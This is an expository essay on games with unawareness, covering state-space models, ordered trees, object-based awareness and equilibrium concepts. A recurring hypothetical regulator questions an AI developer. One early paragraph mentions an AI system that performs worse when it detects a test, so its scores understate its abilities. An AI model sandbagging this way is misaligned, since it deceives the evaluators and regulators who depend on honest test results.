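# Games with unawareness and the elicitation of information from strategic developers

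## Unawareness and how it differs from uncertainty

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one person's best choice depends on what others choose. In its standard models, a player may not know the other side's costs, intentions or past moves, but she could in principle list everything that might be the case. Games with unawareness drop that assumption. A player is unaware of something when she cannot conceive of it, so it does not appear on her list even as a remote possibility. Computer scientists and economists have studied such players since the late 1980s, the economists partly because unforeseen events may explain why people do not write the contracts that theory predicts. The same difficulty arises wherever one party has to ask another for information, because what she can learn may depend on knowing what to ask about.

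A hypothetical regulator is reviewing a new AI system and can send written questions to its developer. She asks about proposition p, that the system can help an outsider break into a computer network. She doesn't ask about a further risk, q, that the system performs worse when it detects a test, so that its test scores understate what it can do. She omits q because it has never occurred to her that a system might behave this way, not because she considered q and judged it too unlikely to include.

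### Four conditions that look alike from outside

The regulator is merely uncertain about p. She can state the question, regards both answers as open, and knows that she does not have the answer. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) makes the same distinction: a person uncertain about an event can conceive of it but does not know whether it obtains, while a person unaware of it has no conception of it. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) adds unawareness to an older distinction in economics between risk and ambiguity. Under risk, people can list the contingencies and attach probabilities to them. Under ambiguity, they can list them but struggle with the probabilities. Under unawareness, the list itself is incomplete.

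Being unaware of q is different from giving it probability zero. A regulator who gives q probability zero has considered it and dismissed it, and if someone asks her about it she will answer "no" with complete confidence. The two can look equivalent because she takes no precautions in either case. Schipper's *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* quotes a referee who called this equivalence "folk wisdom" among readers of the literature, and answers with a test based on choices. In the test, someone is buying a firm that may face a lawsuit. Contract 1 makes the buyer responsible for the lawsuit, and contract 2 makes the seller responsible. Contract 3 also makes the seller responsible, but the buyer owes the seller an extra payment if no lawsuit comes. A buyer who gives the lawsuit probability zero is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but prefers either to contract 3, because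 she is certain she would have to make the extra payment. An unaware buyer is indifferent among all three. No probability assignment can produce that pattern, because an event and its negation cannot both have probability zero.

The test can itself make the buyer aware of lawsuits, because anyone who reads contract 3 carefully reads the word "lawsuit". In Schipper's main model, the contracts on offer do not change what the buyer can conceive of, and he concedes that where they do, choices reveal very little about unawareness. The same problem would arise with the regulator, because any questionnaire that tested whether she is unaware of q would make her aware of it.

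This is also why unawareness is not the same as failing to understand a word. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of AIDS. They mean that she did not foresee such a disease, not that she could not have said what AIDS was if asked. If someone had asked her, she would surely have known that she did not know.

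Finally, a person may suspect that her list is too short. A family physician sends a patient to a specialist because the specialist will think of diseases she has never heard of, an example that Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, borrows from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo. This is awareness of unawareness. It never extends to the particular gap: to know that q is the thing she is missing, the regulator would need to have q in mind already, and then she would not be missing it. But it does change her behaviour. She can add "what else should I have asked?" to the questionnaire, even though she cannot write the question about q. (What she should conclude if the developer leaves that item blank depends on the developer's motives, and needs a model of disclosure.)

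Now suppose someone tells the unaware regulator that the system may or may not perform worse when it detects a test. This is true whatever the system does, so it carries no information in the ordinary sense, and a regulator who was already uncertain about q, or certain that it was false, would gain nothing from it. But the unaware regulator can now ask whether q is true, commission a test, or write a rule. A developer could therefore make a regulator aware of q without revealing whether it is true.

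### Why a single list of states does not work

Economists usually represent knowledge with a set Ω of states, each of them a complete description of how things might be. An event is a set of states. "The system can help an intruder", for instance, is the set of all states in which it can. At each state ω the agent considers some set of states P(ω) possible, and she knows an event E at ω if E holds throughout P(ω). The knowledge operator K collects the states at which this happens:

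K(E) = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ E}

K(E) is an event, so K can apply to it again. K¬K(E), where ¬ means "not", is the event that she knows she does not know E.

In the textbook version, the sets P(ω) divide Ω into separate cells, so anyone who does not know something knows that she does not know it. This works for p but not for q. Dekel and colleagues mention a man who plans a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wants (this happened to the economist Oliver Hart). He does not know about the prohibition, and it would be absurd to say he knows that he does not know.

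The obvious repair is to let the cells overlap. Dekel and colleagues try this on a variation of Sherlock Holmes's dog that did not bark. A human intruder (state a) would have made the dog bark, and a canine intruder (state b) would have made the cat howl. Holmes hears neither and concludes that nobody came (state c), while Watson hears neither and concludes nothing. Watson's possibility sets are therefore P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {a, b, c}. He does not know that there was a human intruder at b or c, and he knows that he is in the set {b, c} only at b. At c, then, he does not know that there was a human intruder and does not know that he does not know, which looks very like unawareness. But if unawareness means a lack of knowledge at every level, the model implies that Watson at c is unaware of the human intruder and yet *aware* of being unaware of it. He may well suspect that he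 has missed something, but if he is unaware of the human intruder, he cannot have identified that as what he missed.

Dekel and colleagues therefore turned the problem round and asked what any sensible unawareness operator would have to satisfy. Let U(E) be the set of states at which the agent is unaware of E. They impose three axioms, for every event E:

- *Plausibility:* U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). An agent unaware of E does not know E and does not know that she does not know it.
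- *KU introspection:* K(U(E)) = ∅. There is no state at which she knows that she is unaware of E in particular.
- *AU introspection:* U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

None of these seems to ask for much. Add one property of knowledge that nearly every standard model has, K(Ω) = Ω, which logicians call necessitation: the agent knows whatever is true in every state. The four together leave no room for unawareness, and the proof takes one line:

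U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

The first step uses AU introspection, and the second applies plausibility to the event U(E). By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so its negation is Ω and the next term is ¬K(Ω), which is empty by necessitation. In the regulator's case, "she does not know that she is unaware of q" is true in every state, so it is a tautology in the model. If she were unaware of q, she could not know this tautology, but necessitation implies that she knows every tautology. She is therefore never unaware of q, or of anything else.

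Giving up necessitation does not help much by itself. Suppose instead that knowledge is monotone, meaning that if E implies F, then knowing E implies knowing F. The same argument still yields U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω), so an agent who is unaware of even one event does not know Ω. By monotonicity, that agent knows no event.

Dekel and colleagues drop both properties and construct a three-state example that satisfies their axioms and allows some real unawareness. But the agent in that example can be aware of a proposition without knowing an obvious tautology about it, just as if a regulator understood p but did not know that p implies p. Once they rule this out with a condition they call weak necessitation, an agent unaware of one thing is again unaware of everything and knows nothing.

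They attribute the problem to using each state in these models as both the analyst's and the agent's description of how the world might be. If the agent cannot conceive of q, her descriptions should include neither q nor its negation, but a standard state space contains no such descriptions.

Some researchers dispute the conclusion. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that an agent with real unawareness obviously violates necessitation, so necessitation is no ground for rejecting the standard model, and proposes a revised version of that model. But given the result about weak necessitation, anyone who keeps a single state space and all three axioms must also give up weak necessitation, which is much harder to do. Fritz and Lederman go further in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016). They deny that the theorem establishes what it is said to establish.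 They distinguish three notions of awareness and hold that standard spaces can model two of them attractively, but allow that the third may be out of reach. I read this as narrowing the theorem without removing the need for a richer model.

### Several state spaces, ordered by what they can express

The best-known remedy in economics gives the agent her own, poorer descriptions of the world. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper 2004, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2006) replaces the single state space with a family of spaces, ordered by how rich their vocabularies are.

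Two spaces are enough to model the regulator. The small space has two states, p and ¬p. The large space has four: (p, q), (p, ¬q), (¬p, q) and (¬p, ¬q). A projection maps the large space to the small one by deleting q, so (p, q) and (p, ¬q) both map to p. An event now consists of every state, in either space, where its description makes sense and is true. The event "p" therefore contains p, (p, q) and (p, ¬q). The event "q" contains (p, q) and (¬p, q), and its negation contains (p, ¬q) and (¬p, ¬q). The two states of the small space belong to neither "q" nor its negation, because q is absent there rather than false.

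Suppose the true state is any of the four in the large space, and the regulator considers possible the two states of the small one. She does not know p, because p is false in one of them. The event "she does not know p" holds at all six states, including the two she considers possible, so she knows that she does not know p, which is ordinary uncertainty. She does not know q either, because the states she considers possible lie outside the event q. But "she does not know q" is an event of the large space only, since q cannot be expressed in the small one, so she does not know that she does not know q. Heifetz and colleagues define unawareness as not knowing something and not knowing that one does not know it.

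The impossibility proof runs in this model almost to the end. It still delivers the conclusion that a person unaware of q does not know the tautology "q or not q". The contradiction never comes, because nothing now forces her to know it. She knows "p or not p", which holds in all six states, whereas the tautology about q holds only where q has a meaning. In fact being aware of q and knowing "q or not q" coincide exactly here, and all three of the axioms hold. The model is static, but it suggests an account of the bare mention. "This may or may not happen" excludes none of the four states in the large space. What it does is move the regulator from the small space to the large one, where she now has four states to consider instead of two. (How she should spread her old probabilities over them is a question about belief revision.)

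An agent who is aware of an event is also aware of its negation, so Heifetz and colleagues treat awareness as attaching to questions. A regulator who uses a questionnaire to elicit information can therefore ask only questions that her own space can express.

The larger advantage of the ordered spaces is that they can model several people with different levels of awareness at once. Suppose the developer knows the true state in the large space. It can then also know that the regulator is reasoning in the small one. She can reason about the developer too, but only in the terms of her own space, so she believes that it knows whether p is true and that there is nothing else for it to know. Even an honest answer about p would leave her believing that she had been told everything.

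Two parties can also each be unaware of something the other has in mind. In an example from Schipper's *Awareness*, the owner of a firm worth $100 a share is aware of a possible lawsuit that would cost $20 a share, and a buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would add $20. Neither can conceive of the other's possibility. The owner values a share at $90 and the buyer at $110, so both strictly want to trade at $100, and each believes the other is indifferent. Standard theorems rule out such purely speculative trade between fully aware traders with the same prior beliefs. But the trade in this example is fragile. If the buyer is willing to trade even with a tax of $1 a share, the owner can no longer think she is indifferent and must conclude that she has a positive reason to buy. Schipper reports a general theorem that, in finite models with a suitable common prior, it cannot be common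 certainty that everyone strictly wants to trade. This example about traders shows nothing about regulators, but it does answer the worry that anything can happen once people differ in what they can conceive of.

### Sentences and objects

In 1988, before ordered spaces were introduced, the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern modeled unawareness with a single set of states. For each agent, they attached to each state a list of the sentences she is aware of. An agent *implicitly* knows a sentence if it holds in every state she considers possible, and *explicitly* knows it if it is also on her list. This approach avoids the impossibility theorem because two sentences can be true in exactly the same states while only one of them is on the list.

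The lists can represent someone who has all the relevant ideas but fails to combine them, or someone whose awareness depends on the order of presentation, such as a reader of search results who stops before the useful one. The ordered spaces cannot do this, because in them anyone aware of p and of q is aware of every combination of the two. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) presents a logic that contains Fagin and Halpern's and can express more. Its example is geometry students who reach the answer or miss it depending on which of the facts they have learned come to mind.

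The drawback is that the model represents an outside analyst's view, so the buyer in the trading example would learn of the lawsuit if she read it. Schipper also finds implicit knowledge hard to make sense of when the agent lacks the concept, and compares it to Newton claiming to know the theory of relativity while being unaware of it. For conception in the narrow sense, however, the choice between lists and ordered spaces is largely a matter of convenience, because the two are equally expressive under suitable restrictions.

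Neither of them, in its basic form, can express the physician's suspicion that there is *something* she has not thought of. Expressing it requires a quantifier, which Board and Chung (2022) provide in *Object-Based Unawareness*. They represent an event as a pair consisting of the set of states in which it holds and the set of objects that its description mentions. "The dog barked" and "the dog barked and the cat either did or did not meow" hold in the same states, but only the latter mentions the cat. An agent is aware of an event when she is aware of every object it mentions. She explicitly knows the event when she is aware of it and it holds in every state she considers possible.

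The regulator can know that there is something of which she is unaware, because that sentence mentions no particular risk, but she cannot know that she is unaware of q, because that sentence mentions q. In one of Board and Chung's applications, a person buying insurance is aware of nothing except his own income, and still knows that the insurer is aware of something he is not. The model also covers people who wrongly believe that nothing has escaped them, whom Board and Chung describe as living in denial, and people who wrongly believe that something has, whom they describe as living in paranoia. A companion paper, *Object-based unawareness: Axioms* (2021), verifies that the introspection axioms still hold in this model.

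Board, Chung and Schipper (2010), in *Two models of unawareness*, show that the ordered-space models can be embedded in the object-based ones, so in that sense nothing is lost by moving to objects. But it becomes harder to see the situation from a particular participant's point of view, because the states are again defined from the analyst's. Holliday has since proposed another option that stays close to the economists' original format, with incomplete descriptions of the world and a separate correspondence for awareness.

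The object-based model suits a regulator who wonders whether her questionnaire is complete, because it can express her doubt directly. If she has no such doubt and the question is what she and the developer each expect the other to do, the ordered spaces are the more natural choice, since each player's view of the situation is already a smaller model inside the large one. The same idea applies to games, where a player may see a tree of moves with some branches missing.

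## How a game is written down when a player cannot conceive of a move

Game theorists usually draw a game with several moves as a tree. It starts from a single point, the root, and branches wherever a player has a choice, with one branch for each available action. Some branching points represent chance events, with a probability on each branch. Every path ends at a point that lists what each player gets. When a player did not see an earlier move and cannot tell which of several points she has reached, theorists group those points into an information set. A player's strategy specifies one action for each of her information sets.

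All of this assumes that every player could draw the whole tree. If one of them cannot conceive of some action, the obvious repair is to erase that branch, since he isn't going to take it anyway. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2012), in *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior*, open with an example in which this repair gives the wrong answer. (The journal *Games and Economic Behavior* published the paper in 2013.)

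### The concert he has not heard of

Two people are each choosing a concert. Her payoff comes first in each cell.

| | He goes to Bach | He goes to Stravinsky | He goes to Mozart |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She goes to Bach** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **She goes to Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **She goes to Mozart** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |

Mozart is his best choice whatever she does, and if he goes there she does best to go too.

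Suppose first that the Mozart concert is in a distant town, that he can get there only if she lends him her car, and that both of them know this. If she lends it, they both go to Mozart and she gets 2. If she keeps it, he can infer that she is going to Bach in the hope of 3, because she has passed up a payoff of 2 and Stravinsky would give her at most 1. He follows her there, because 1 is better than nothing. She foresees this and keeps the car. His reasoning is an example of forward induction, which means inferring what a player will do next from the options she has passed up. An ordinary game tree can represent this situation.

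Now suppose that the Mozart concert is in town but he has never heard of it, and she can tell him. In one respect nothing has changed, because he can still go to Mozart only if she does something first. But if she says nothing, he can't ask himself why, since he has no idea that there was anything to say. He sees two concerts and no earlier move, and either concert is a reasonable choice. Her silence is therefore a gamble. If she thinks he will pick Bach with probability q, keeping quiet and going to Bach is worth 3q to her, while telling him is worth 2, so she should keep quiet only if q is at least 2/3. (The manuscript's appendix gives 1/4, which is the right cutoff for choosing Bach over Stravinsky once she has kept quiet, but not for keeping quiet in the first place. The slip does not affect the conclusion that she could reasonably do either.)

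### Building the game from several trees

A single ordinary tree cannot represent the second version, because after she stays silent, he has in mind a game in which silence is not a possible move. Heifetz and colleagues therefore write the game as a family of trees, consisting of a full tree with every physically possible move and smaller trees made by erasing moves from it. Every end point of a smaller tree must also be an end point of the full tree, and whoever moves at a remaining point must keep at least one action, so erasing moves can remove outcomes but not create them.

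Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, add that a tree may not leave out a point in the middle of a path while keeping the points on either side. They also require that any two trees in the family have a smallest tree containing both, so that whatever move a player discovers, some tree represents everything she is now aware of. The trees apply the previous section's ordering of state spaces to moves.

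For every point in every tree, the modeler specifies the information set of the player whose turn it is. Unlike in an ordinary game, that set may lie in a smaller tree than the point itself. The concert game has two trees. The full one begins with her choice of whether to tell him, and the small one contains only Bach and Stravinsky, with no opening move. If she keeps quiet, the game is at a point in the full tree, but his information set is in the small one.

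If she tells him, his information set lies in the full tree, so he can see that she could have kept quiet and ask why she didn't. She gains from telling him only if she means to go to Mozart herself, so he can expect to find her there and get 6 instead of 4. Heifetz and colleagues think it implausible that a player in his position would dismiss his new awareness as an accident. He should try to work out why she told him, a question he cannot ask when she keeps quiet.

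An ordinary information set contains the points a player considers possible, which are also exactly the points at which the player is in that state of mind. Here the two sets differ. After her silence, he thinks only the point in the small tree is possible, but he is in the same state of mind at the corresponding point of the full tree, where play actually is.

Several conditions keep the trees and information sets consistent with one another. The one with no counterpart in ordinary games is that a player expects all her later information sets to lie in the tree she has in mind now. Heifetz and colleagues call this "no divining of currently unimaginable paths". She does not expect to discover a new move or forget an old one, even if the next move will change which moves she is aware of.

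Another condition is that every action a player believes she has must really be available at that point in the game. This lets the modeler trace actual play. Suppose a player can go left, middle or right but is unaware of middle. To find out what she does, the modeler goes from that point in the full tree to her information set in the smaller one, finds her choice there (left, say), and applies it in the full tree.

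The players also have perfect recall, meaning that each remembers her own past information sets and actions. In Foo and Schipper's equivalent version, a player's record of what she has experienced and done must be the same at every point she considers possible as at the point where she actually is, even if the points belong to different trees. In games of pure unawareness, a player's information set also never lies in a tree that contains more than the one where play stands. Together, these requirements imply that players can gain awareness during a game but never lose it, so the games cannot represent a regulator that loses awareness of a risk when its only expert on that risk leaves.

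### Why chance cannot pick the tree

In 1967 the economist John Harsanyi showed how to handle players with different information inside an ordinary game, by adding an opening move in which chance decides who knows what. Heifetz and colleagues show that letting chance pick the tree in the same way fails for unawareness. In their example, a single player has actions a, b and c and is unaware of c. Chance puts her either at a point with all three actions or at a point with only a and b, and in both cases she believes she is at the second. In an ordinary tree, her information set cannot contain only the second point, because it would leave out a point where she has the same beliefs. It also cannot contain both, because her available actions must be the same throughout an information set.

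Her beliefs could also change in a way that updating a prior probability does not produce. She would start out certain that chance had picked one tree and could later become certain that it had picked another, even if nothing in the play itself had surprised her.

Alternatively, the player can see the whole tree but assign probability zero to some branches. The previous section used a test based on contracts to distinguish zero probability from unawareness. The two can also lead to different decisions in a game with communication. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, a decision maker chooses between policies 0 and 1 after hearing a recommendation from an expert who has observed the state of the world. Policy 0 is right in state 0 and policy 1 in state 1. Both lose 1 if the decision maker chooses the wrong policy, and the expert loses a further 10 for a false recommendation. The decision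 maker initially takes only state 0 seriously, and then hears the expert recommend policy 1.

If she has considered state 1 and given it probability zero, she can still make sense of the advice. She concludes that state 1 must have occurred after all, and follows the expert's advice. If she is unaware of state 1, nothing in her tree explains why a sensible expert would say "1", so she concludes that the expert has behaved irrationally and keeps to policy 0. Heifetz and colleagues add a further possibility, in which the surprise makes her imagine a new state where policy 1 suits the expert and harms her. She then rejects good advice because she suspects the expert's motive. This last case goes beyond unawareness, because the state she imagines does not exist. A regulator who received a true but unexplained warning from a developer could, in principle, make either mistake.

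### Strategies that nobody could plan

In an ordinary game a player can settle her whole strategy before the first move, but an unaware player can't, because some of her information sets lie in trees she has not thought of. Heifetz and colleagues still define a strategy as one action for every information set in every tree, but they interpret each action as the answer to a hypothetical question about what she would do if the points in that set were the ones she considered possible. In a 2009 draft of *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* they add that such a question may not be meaningful to her, so the answer has to come from the modeler.

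A player's strategy includes answers that she could not give and may never need, because they describe what other players believe she might do. In the concert game, her strategy has four parts: whether to tell him about Mozart, where to go if she has told him, where to go if she hasn't, and where to go in the small tree. She knows about all three concerts, so the small tree is never her own view, and the fourth part never guides her actions. It describes what he thinks she might do when he hasn't heard about Mozart. If she doesn't tell him, her only reasonable choice is Bach. But his beliefs are about the fourth part, where Stravinsky is just as reasonable, so he cannot infer that she is going to Bach.

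In the example of the suspicious decision maker, she has no information set in the tree that describes what can really happen, because she always has a different tree in mind. The expert's strategy must still specify what he would recommend in the state she wrongly imagines. That state will never occur, but how she reads his recommendation depends on what she believes he would do in it.

A player who has tree T in mind can form beliefs about only part of any player's strategy. Foo and Schipper call this part a T-partial strategy. It covers the information sets in T and in any further trees that players within T might have in mind. Two observers with different awareness levels may therefore hold beliefs about different parts of the same player's strategy, and both may be right about the parts they consider.

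### Two other ways to write the game down

Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, distinguish a player's information from her awareness. They take an ordinary game and label each point with the awareness level of the player who moves there, defined as the set of paths she is aware of. They call the result an augmented game. A full description needs one augmented game from the viewpoint of an all-knowing modeler and one for each game that some player might take to be the real one. A function maps each point in each of these games to the game that the player moving there believes she is in, and to her information set within that game.

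The running example has two players. A can end the game at once, which gives each player 1, or pass the move to B. B can then play down, which gives A 2 and B 3, or across, which gives A 0 and B 2. Both players are aware of every move, but A thinks there is a probability p that B has not thought of playing down. A's version of the game therefore opens with a chance move that determines what B is aware of, while the modeler's version has no such move. If B plays down whenever he is aware of that option, A's expected payoff from passing is 2(1 − p). A therefore passes if p is below one half and is indifferent if p is exactly one half. If p is higher, A ends the game, and both players miss a better outcome because A wrongly suspects that B is unaware of a move.

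The definition takes 25 numbered conditions, and Heifetz and colleagues consider their own framework significantly simpler. They start from a tree of physical moves alone and add information sets only in the trees that represent a player's view. Halpern and Rêgo's underlying game already has information sets, so they need extra conditions to tie those to the information sets in each player's version. In return they gain a good deal of flexibility, since relaxing some conditions lets players disagree about payoffs, whose turn comes next, and the odds of chance moves. Unlike Heifetz and colleagues, they also give a player a separate "local" strategy for each game she might take to be real. These strategies need not be related, since discovering one new move might change her whole approach.

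*Games with Unawareness* (Feinberg, 2020) represents unawareness using only a collection of standard games. One game represents how Alice sees the situation, another how she thinks Bob sees it, another how she thinks Bob thinks she sees it, and so on without limit. When the players move in sequence, each decision point has its own view. The main requirement is that whatever Alice thinks Bob is considering must also be in her own game. She must also think that Bob has a correct idea of his own view, and leaving a player out of a game must not introduce new payoffs.

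This notation shows clearly how a player can be wrong about another player's view of the game. In one of Feinberg's examples, Alice has a third action that she thinks Bob doesn't know about. Bob does know about it, and he knows that she thinks he doesn't. In the game she believes he is playing, the natural outcome gives each of them 3. She expects him to play for that outcome, so she uses the third action to get 4. He anticipates this and responds to the third action, which leaves her with 0 and him with 1. The full game has an equilibrium that gives each of them 2. Both players know every action and reason correctly from their beliefs, but they still do worse than if the third action had been openly known.

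Feinberg's players can also be unaware of a person. Alice, a baker, owes Bob's coffee shop a delivery on Monday, and Bob notices unexpected road work on her route. If he says nothing, she tries to deliver anyway, and his expected payoff is 0. If he calls her, she invokes the contract's clause on unforeseen events and delivers on Tuesday at full price, which leaves him with −2. He therefore keeps quiet. But he is unaware of Alice's employee Carol, who lives near the road work and gains by texting Alice about it. After the text, Alice delivers on Tuesday, and Bob gets −2 anyway. The model needs separate games for Alice's view when she is unaware of the road work, for Bob's view, and for the situation that includes Carol. The example shows that keeping quiet can fail because of a person the silent party has overlooked.

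A drawback of Feinberg's approach is that it needs many games. Heifetz and colleagues object that, in a 2009 draft of his paper, even an ordinary game needs infinitely many copies of the same tree. Feinberg replies, in effect, that players who start from different building blocks would each construct a different model, so a single space containing all the views is hard to work with. He also proves that every player's view, and every view of a view, is a game with unawareness, so the players model the situation in the same way as the analyst. His definition allows players to forget, and perfect recall requires two extra conditions.

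Foo and Schipper point out that all of these approaches model the same basic kind of unawareness. The ordered trees are usually the shortest way to describe what one party learns when another speaks. Feinberg's hierarchy is more convenient when the question is what each party thinks the other has thought of.

### Moves a player only suspects

So far every player takes her own tree to be complete. Halpern and Rêgo relax this assumption with "virtual" moves. If a player suspects that an opponent can do something she has not thought of, her version of the game includes an unnamed move for him at that point. If she has no idea what would follow the move, she assigns it payoffs that reflect how good or bad she expects it to be. They compare this to a chess program, which searches to a certain depth and then estimates the value of the position it has reached. A country that suspects its enemy of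 having some unknown technology might be more willing to seek peace, and someone who expects to learn of further options might put off a decision.

Heifetz and colleagues borrow the idea for a story about a professor and a doctoral student who want the same thing. The student can think of two dissertation topics. The professor can keep silent, suggest a topic, or point the student to a book. Before reading the book, the student pictures a game tree in which it leads to "something", and he expects to gain more by reading it than by having the professor tell him. When he reads it, he finds two new topics, one worse than anything he had considered and the other much better, and the reading turns out to be worth more than he had expected. Because his earlier tree contained a placeholder that stood for no particular topic, it breaks the rule that a player's view only leaves things out of the true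 tree. The model therefore needs the more general version of the framework.

The hypothetical regulator could add the question "what else should I have asked?" to her questionnaire, and it would take the same form. Her tree would include a move in which the developer gives an answer she cannot describe, and a guess at what that answer would be worth to her. The true game does not determine that guess. If she sets it too low, she may not ask the question, even though the answer might have been the most valuable one on the form.

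### Randomizing once or at every turn

A player can randomize by drawing one complete strategy before the game begins (a mixed strategy) or by randomizing separately at each information set (a behavior strategy). Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that in ordinary games every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavior strategy exactly when the player has perfect recall. The theorem matters even if nobody randomizes, because a probability distribution over a player's strategies can also represent another player's uncertainty about what she will do.

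Under unawareness the mixed strategy makes even less sense as something a player chooses, because she cannot draw from a set of strategies that she cannot conceive of. Foo and Schipper prove that half of the theorem survives: with perfect recall, every mixed strategy still has an equivalent behavior strategy. To construct it, take an information set h and an action a. The probability of a at h is

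(weight on strategies that allow h and choose a there) ÷ (weight on strategies that allow h)

where the weights come from the mixed strategy. (If the denominator is zero, any probabilities will do.) Multiply these fractions along a path and each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves the total weight on strategies that allow the end of the path. Perfect recall is what makes the fraction well defined. It guarantees that the same strategies of hers allow every point in h, and also the point where play actually stands, even when that point is in a richer tree.

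The other half fails, because the two kinds of randomizing can be equivalent without perfect recall. In Foo and Schipper's counterexample, a single player can physically go left or right but is unaware of right. If she went right, she would then believe that she had gone left, which violates perfect recall. But no strategy can select an action she is unaware of, so the violation never affects play and the equivalence holds. It would break down if the model let her go right without realizing it. Foo and Schipper do not consider such a mistake absurd, since a fighter pilot in a crowded cockpit may press a button he was not even considering and never notice. They exclude such cases because they want a benchmark of rational play, in which people choose only among options they can conceive of.

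Foo and Schipper also had to decide what "equivalent" means, because where a player expects a strategy to lead can differ from where play goes. Suppose one player's strategy is to go left in the full tree and right in the small one. Another player, who can conceive only of the small tree and has correct beliefs about the part of her strategy he can conceive of, expects her to go right, but she goes left. Foo and Schipper say that her strategy "reaches" the point he expects, while a different point "occurs". The equivalence holds in both senses, including for partial strategies. An analyst can therefore represent a less aware player's beliefs about a more aware one as a separate set of probabilities at each information set in the less aware player's view of the game.

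## Solution concepts: equilibrium, rationalizability and discovery

A family of trees describes what the players can do and what each of them can conceive of, but not what they will do. To predict that, game theorists use a solution concept, a rule that picks out the strategies reasonable players might choose. The best known is Nash equilibrium, which consists of one strategy for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only her own, even if she knew everyone else's.

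This becomes a problem when a player is unaware of a move. In the previous section's game, A can end play, for 1 each, or pass to B, who can play down (2 for A, 3 for B) or across (0 for A, 2 for B). Passing by A and playing down by B form a Nash equilibrium. But if A is unaware that B can play down, A will end the game. Halpern and Rêgo point out that A cannot even contemplate the move that makes passing worthwhile, let alone know that B intends it.

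### Equilibrium among players who see different games

Halpern and Rêgo require each of a player's local strategies, one for every game she might take to be real, to be optimal within its own game. Write σ for the whole collection of strategies, and σ(i, Γ) for the strategy player i uses when she thinks she is playing game Γ. The collection is a generalized Nash equilibrium if, for every player i, every such game Γ and every alternative strategy τ for that game,

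EU(i, Γ, σ) ≥ EU(i, Γ, σ with τ in place of σ(i, Γ))

where EU is player i's expected payoff in Γ. In effect, one person with two successive views of the game counts as two players. Halpern and Rêgo's defence of this is that by the time she discovers a new move, it is too late to revise what she did before, and until she discovers it, she cannot prepare for it. All she can do is play well in the game she has in mind.

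When A and B both know every move but A puts probability p on B's not having thought of playing down, the play described earlier is a generalized Nash equilibrium. In it, A passes if p is below one half and ends the game if p is above one half. Another equilibrium exists for every p. There, A ends the game because A expects B to play across even if B has thought of playing down. Playing across would leave B worse off by 1 if B got a turn, but B never does, so B cannot gain by changing the plan.

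Every game in Halpern and Rêgo's framework has at least one generalized Nash equilibrium, including games in which players suspect that they are missing something. The proof combines all the players' games into a single ordinary game, in which chance first picks one of them. For each player and each game she might take to be real, the combined game has a separate player, whose payoff counts only if chance picks that game. The combined game may have infinitely many players, but each one's payoff depends on only finitely many others, which is enough to guarantee a Nash equilibrium. Its Nash equilibria correspond exactly to the generalized equilibria of the original game. The combined game is a device for calculation, and nobody in the original situation thinks that chance is choosing between games, so it doesn't conflict with the earlier point that chance cannot pick the tree.

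Feinberg's extended Nash equilibrium, in *Games with Unawareness*, applies the same idea to his hierarchy of views, and he too proves existence under standard conditions. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma ten times. Mutual cooperation gives each of them 2 a round, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and mutual defection gives both nothing. With full awareness, backward induction implies that both will defect in every round. But suppose each of them knows about defection, believes the other has never thought of it, and expects any defection to reveal it. Each then plans to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, expecting a total of 21. Since both do this, each gets 18 and is surprised by the other's last move.

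### Where would players learn the equilibrium?

Alice and Bob could not play this way a second time, because each now knows that the other can defect. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021), in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, object to equilibrium for this reason. In an equilibrium, each player responds optimally to what the others actually do, so the players must know what the others do. The usual explanation is that they have played before and settled into a stable pattern. But if awareness changes during play, they cannot have played this game before, because playing it once would have made it a different game.

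*Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper 2021, also in the 2018 version) illustrates the objection with a simple game. A principal can do a job herself, which gives her 1 and her agent 7, or delegate it to him. She is aware of two things he might do if she delegates. One would give her 10 and him 5, and the other would give her 5 and him 6. She is unaware of his third option, which would give her nothing and him 10.

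She delegates because she prefers both outcomes she foresees to a payoff of 1. He takes the third option. Every solution concept that researchers had proposed for games with unawareness predicts this, including the ones Heifetz, Meier and Schipper favour. Schipper accepts the prediction but denies that it describes an equilibrium, because the player who delegated would not do so again.

There is still a good case for keeping equilibrium. The objection applies only where play reveals something, and often play reveals nothing. If A overestimates the chance that B is unaware of a move, A ends the game at once, B never gets to show otherwise, and they could repeat this indefinitely. One could also reply that an unaware player may have played her smaller game many times with other people. Someone who brings a new move to that game could then predict her behaviour from experience, at least until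 she discovers the move.

Equilibrium also gives sharper predictions. Feinberg shows that games with simultaneous moves and unawareness can be translated into ordinary games of incomplete information, in which players are unsure about one another's circumstances. The usual equilibria of the translated game allow everything his extended version of rationalizability allows, but his extended Nash equilibrium rules some of it out. An analyst who gives up equilibrium will often have to accept a longer list of possible outcomes. I think this is right for a first meeting between strangers, because the shorter list depends on knowledge they don't have.

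### Removing strategies round by round

Rationalizability starts with all the strategies in the game and repeatedly removes those that no reasonable belief could justify, without assuming that players know what the others will do. For games with several moves, Heifetz and colleagues adapted a version called extensive-form rationalizability, which David Pearce introduced in 1984 and Pierpaolo Battigalli reformulated in 1997.

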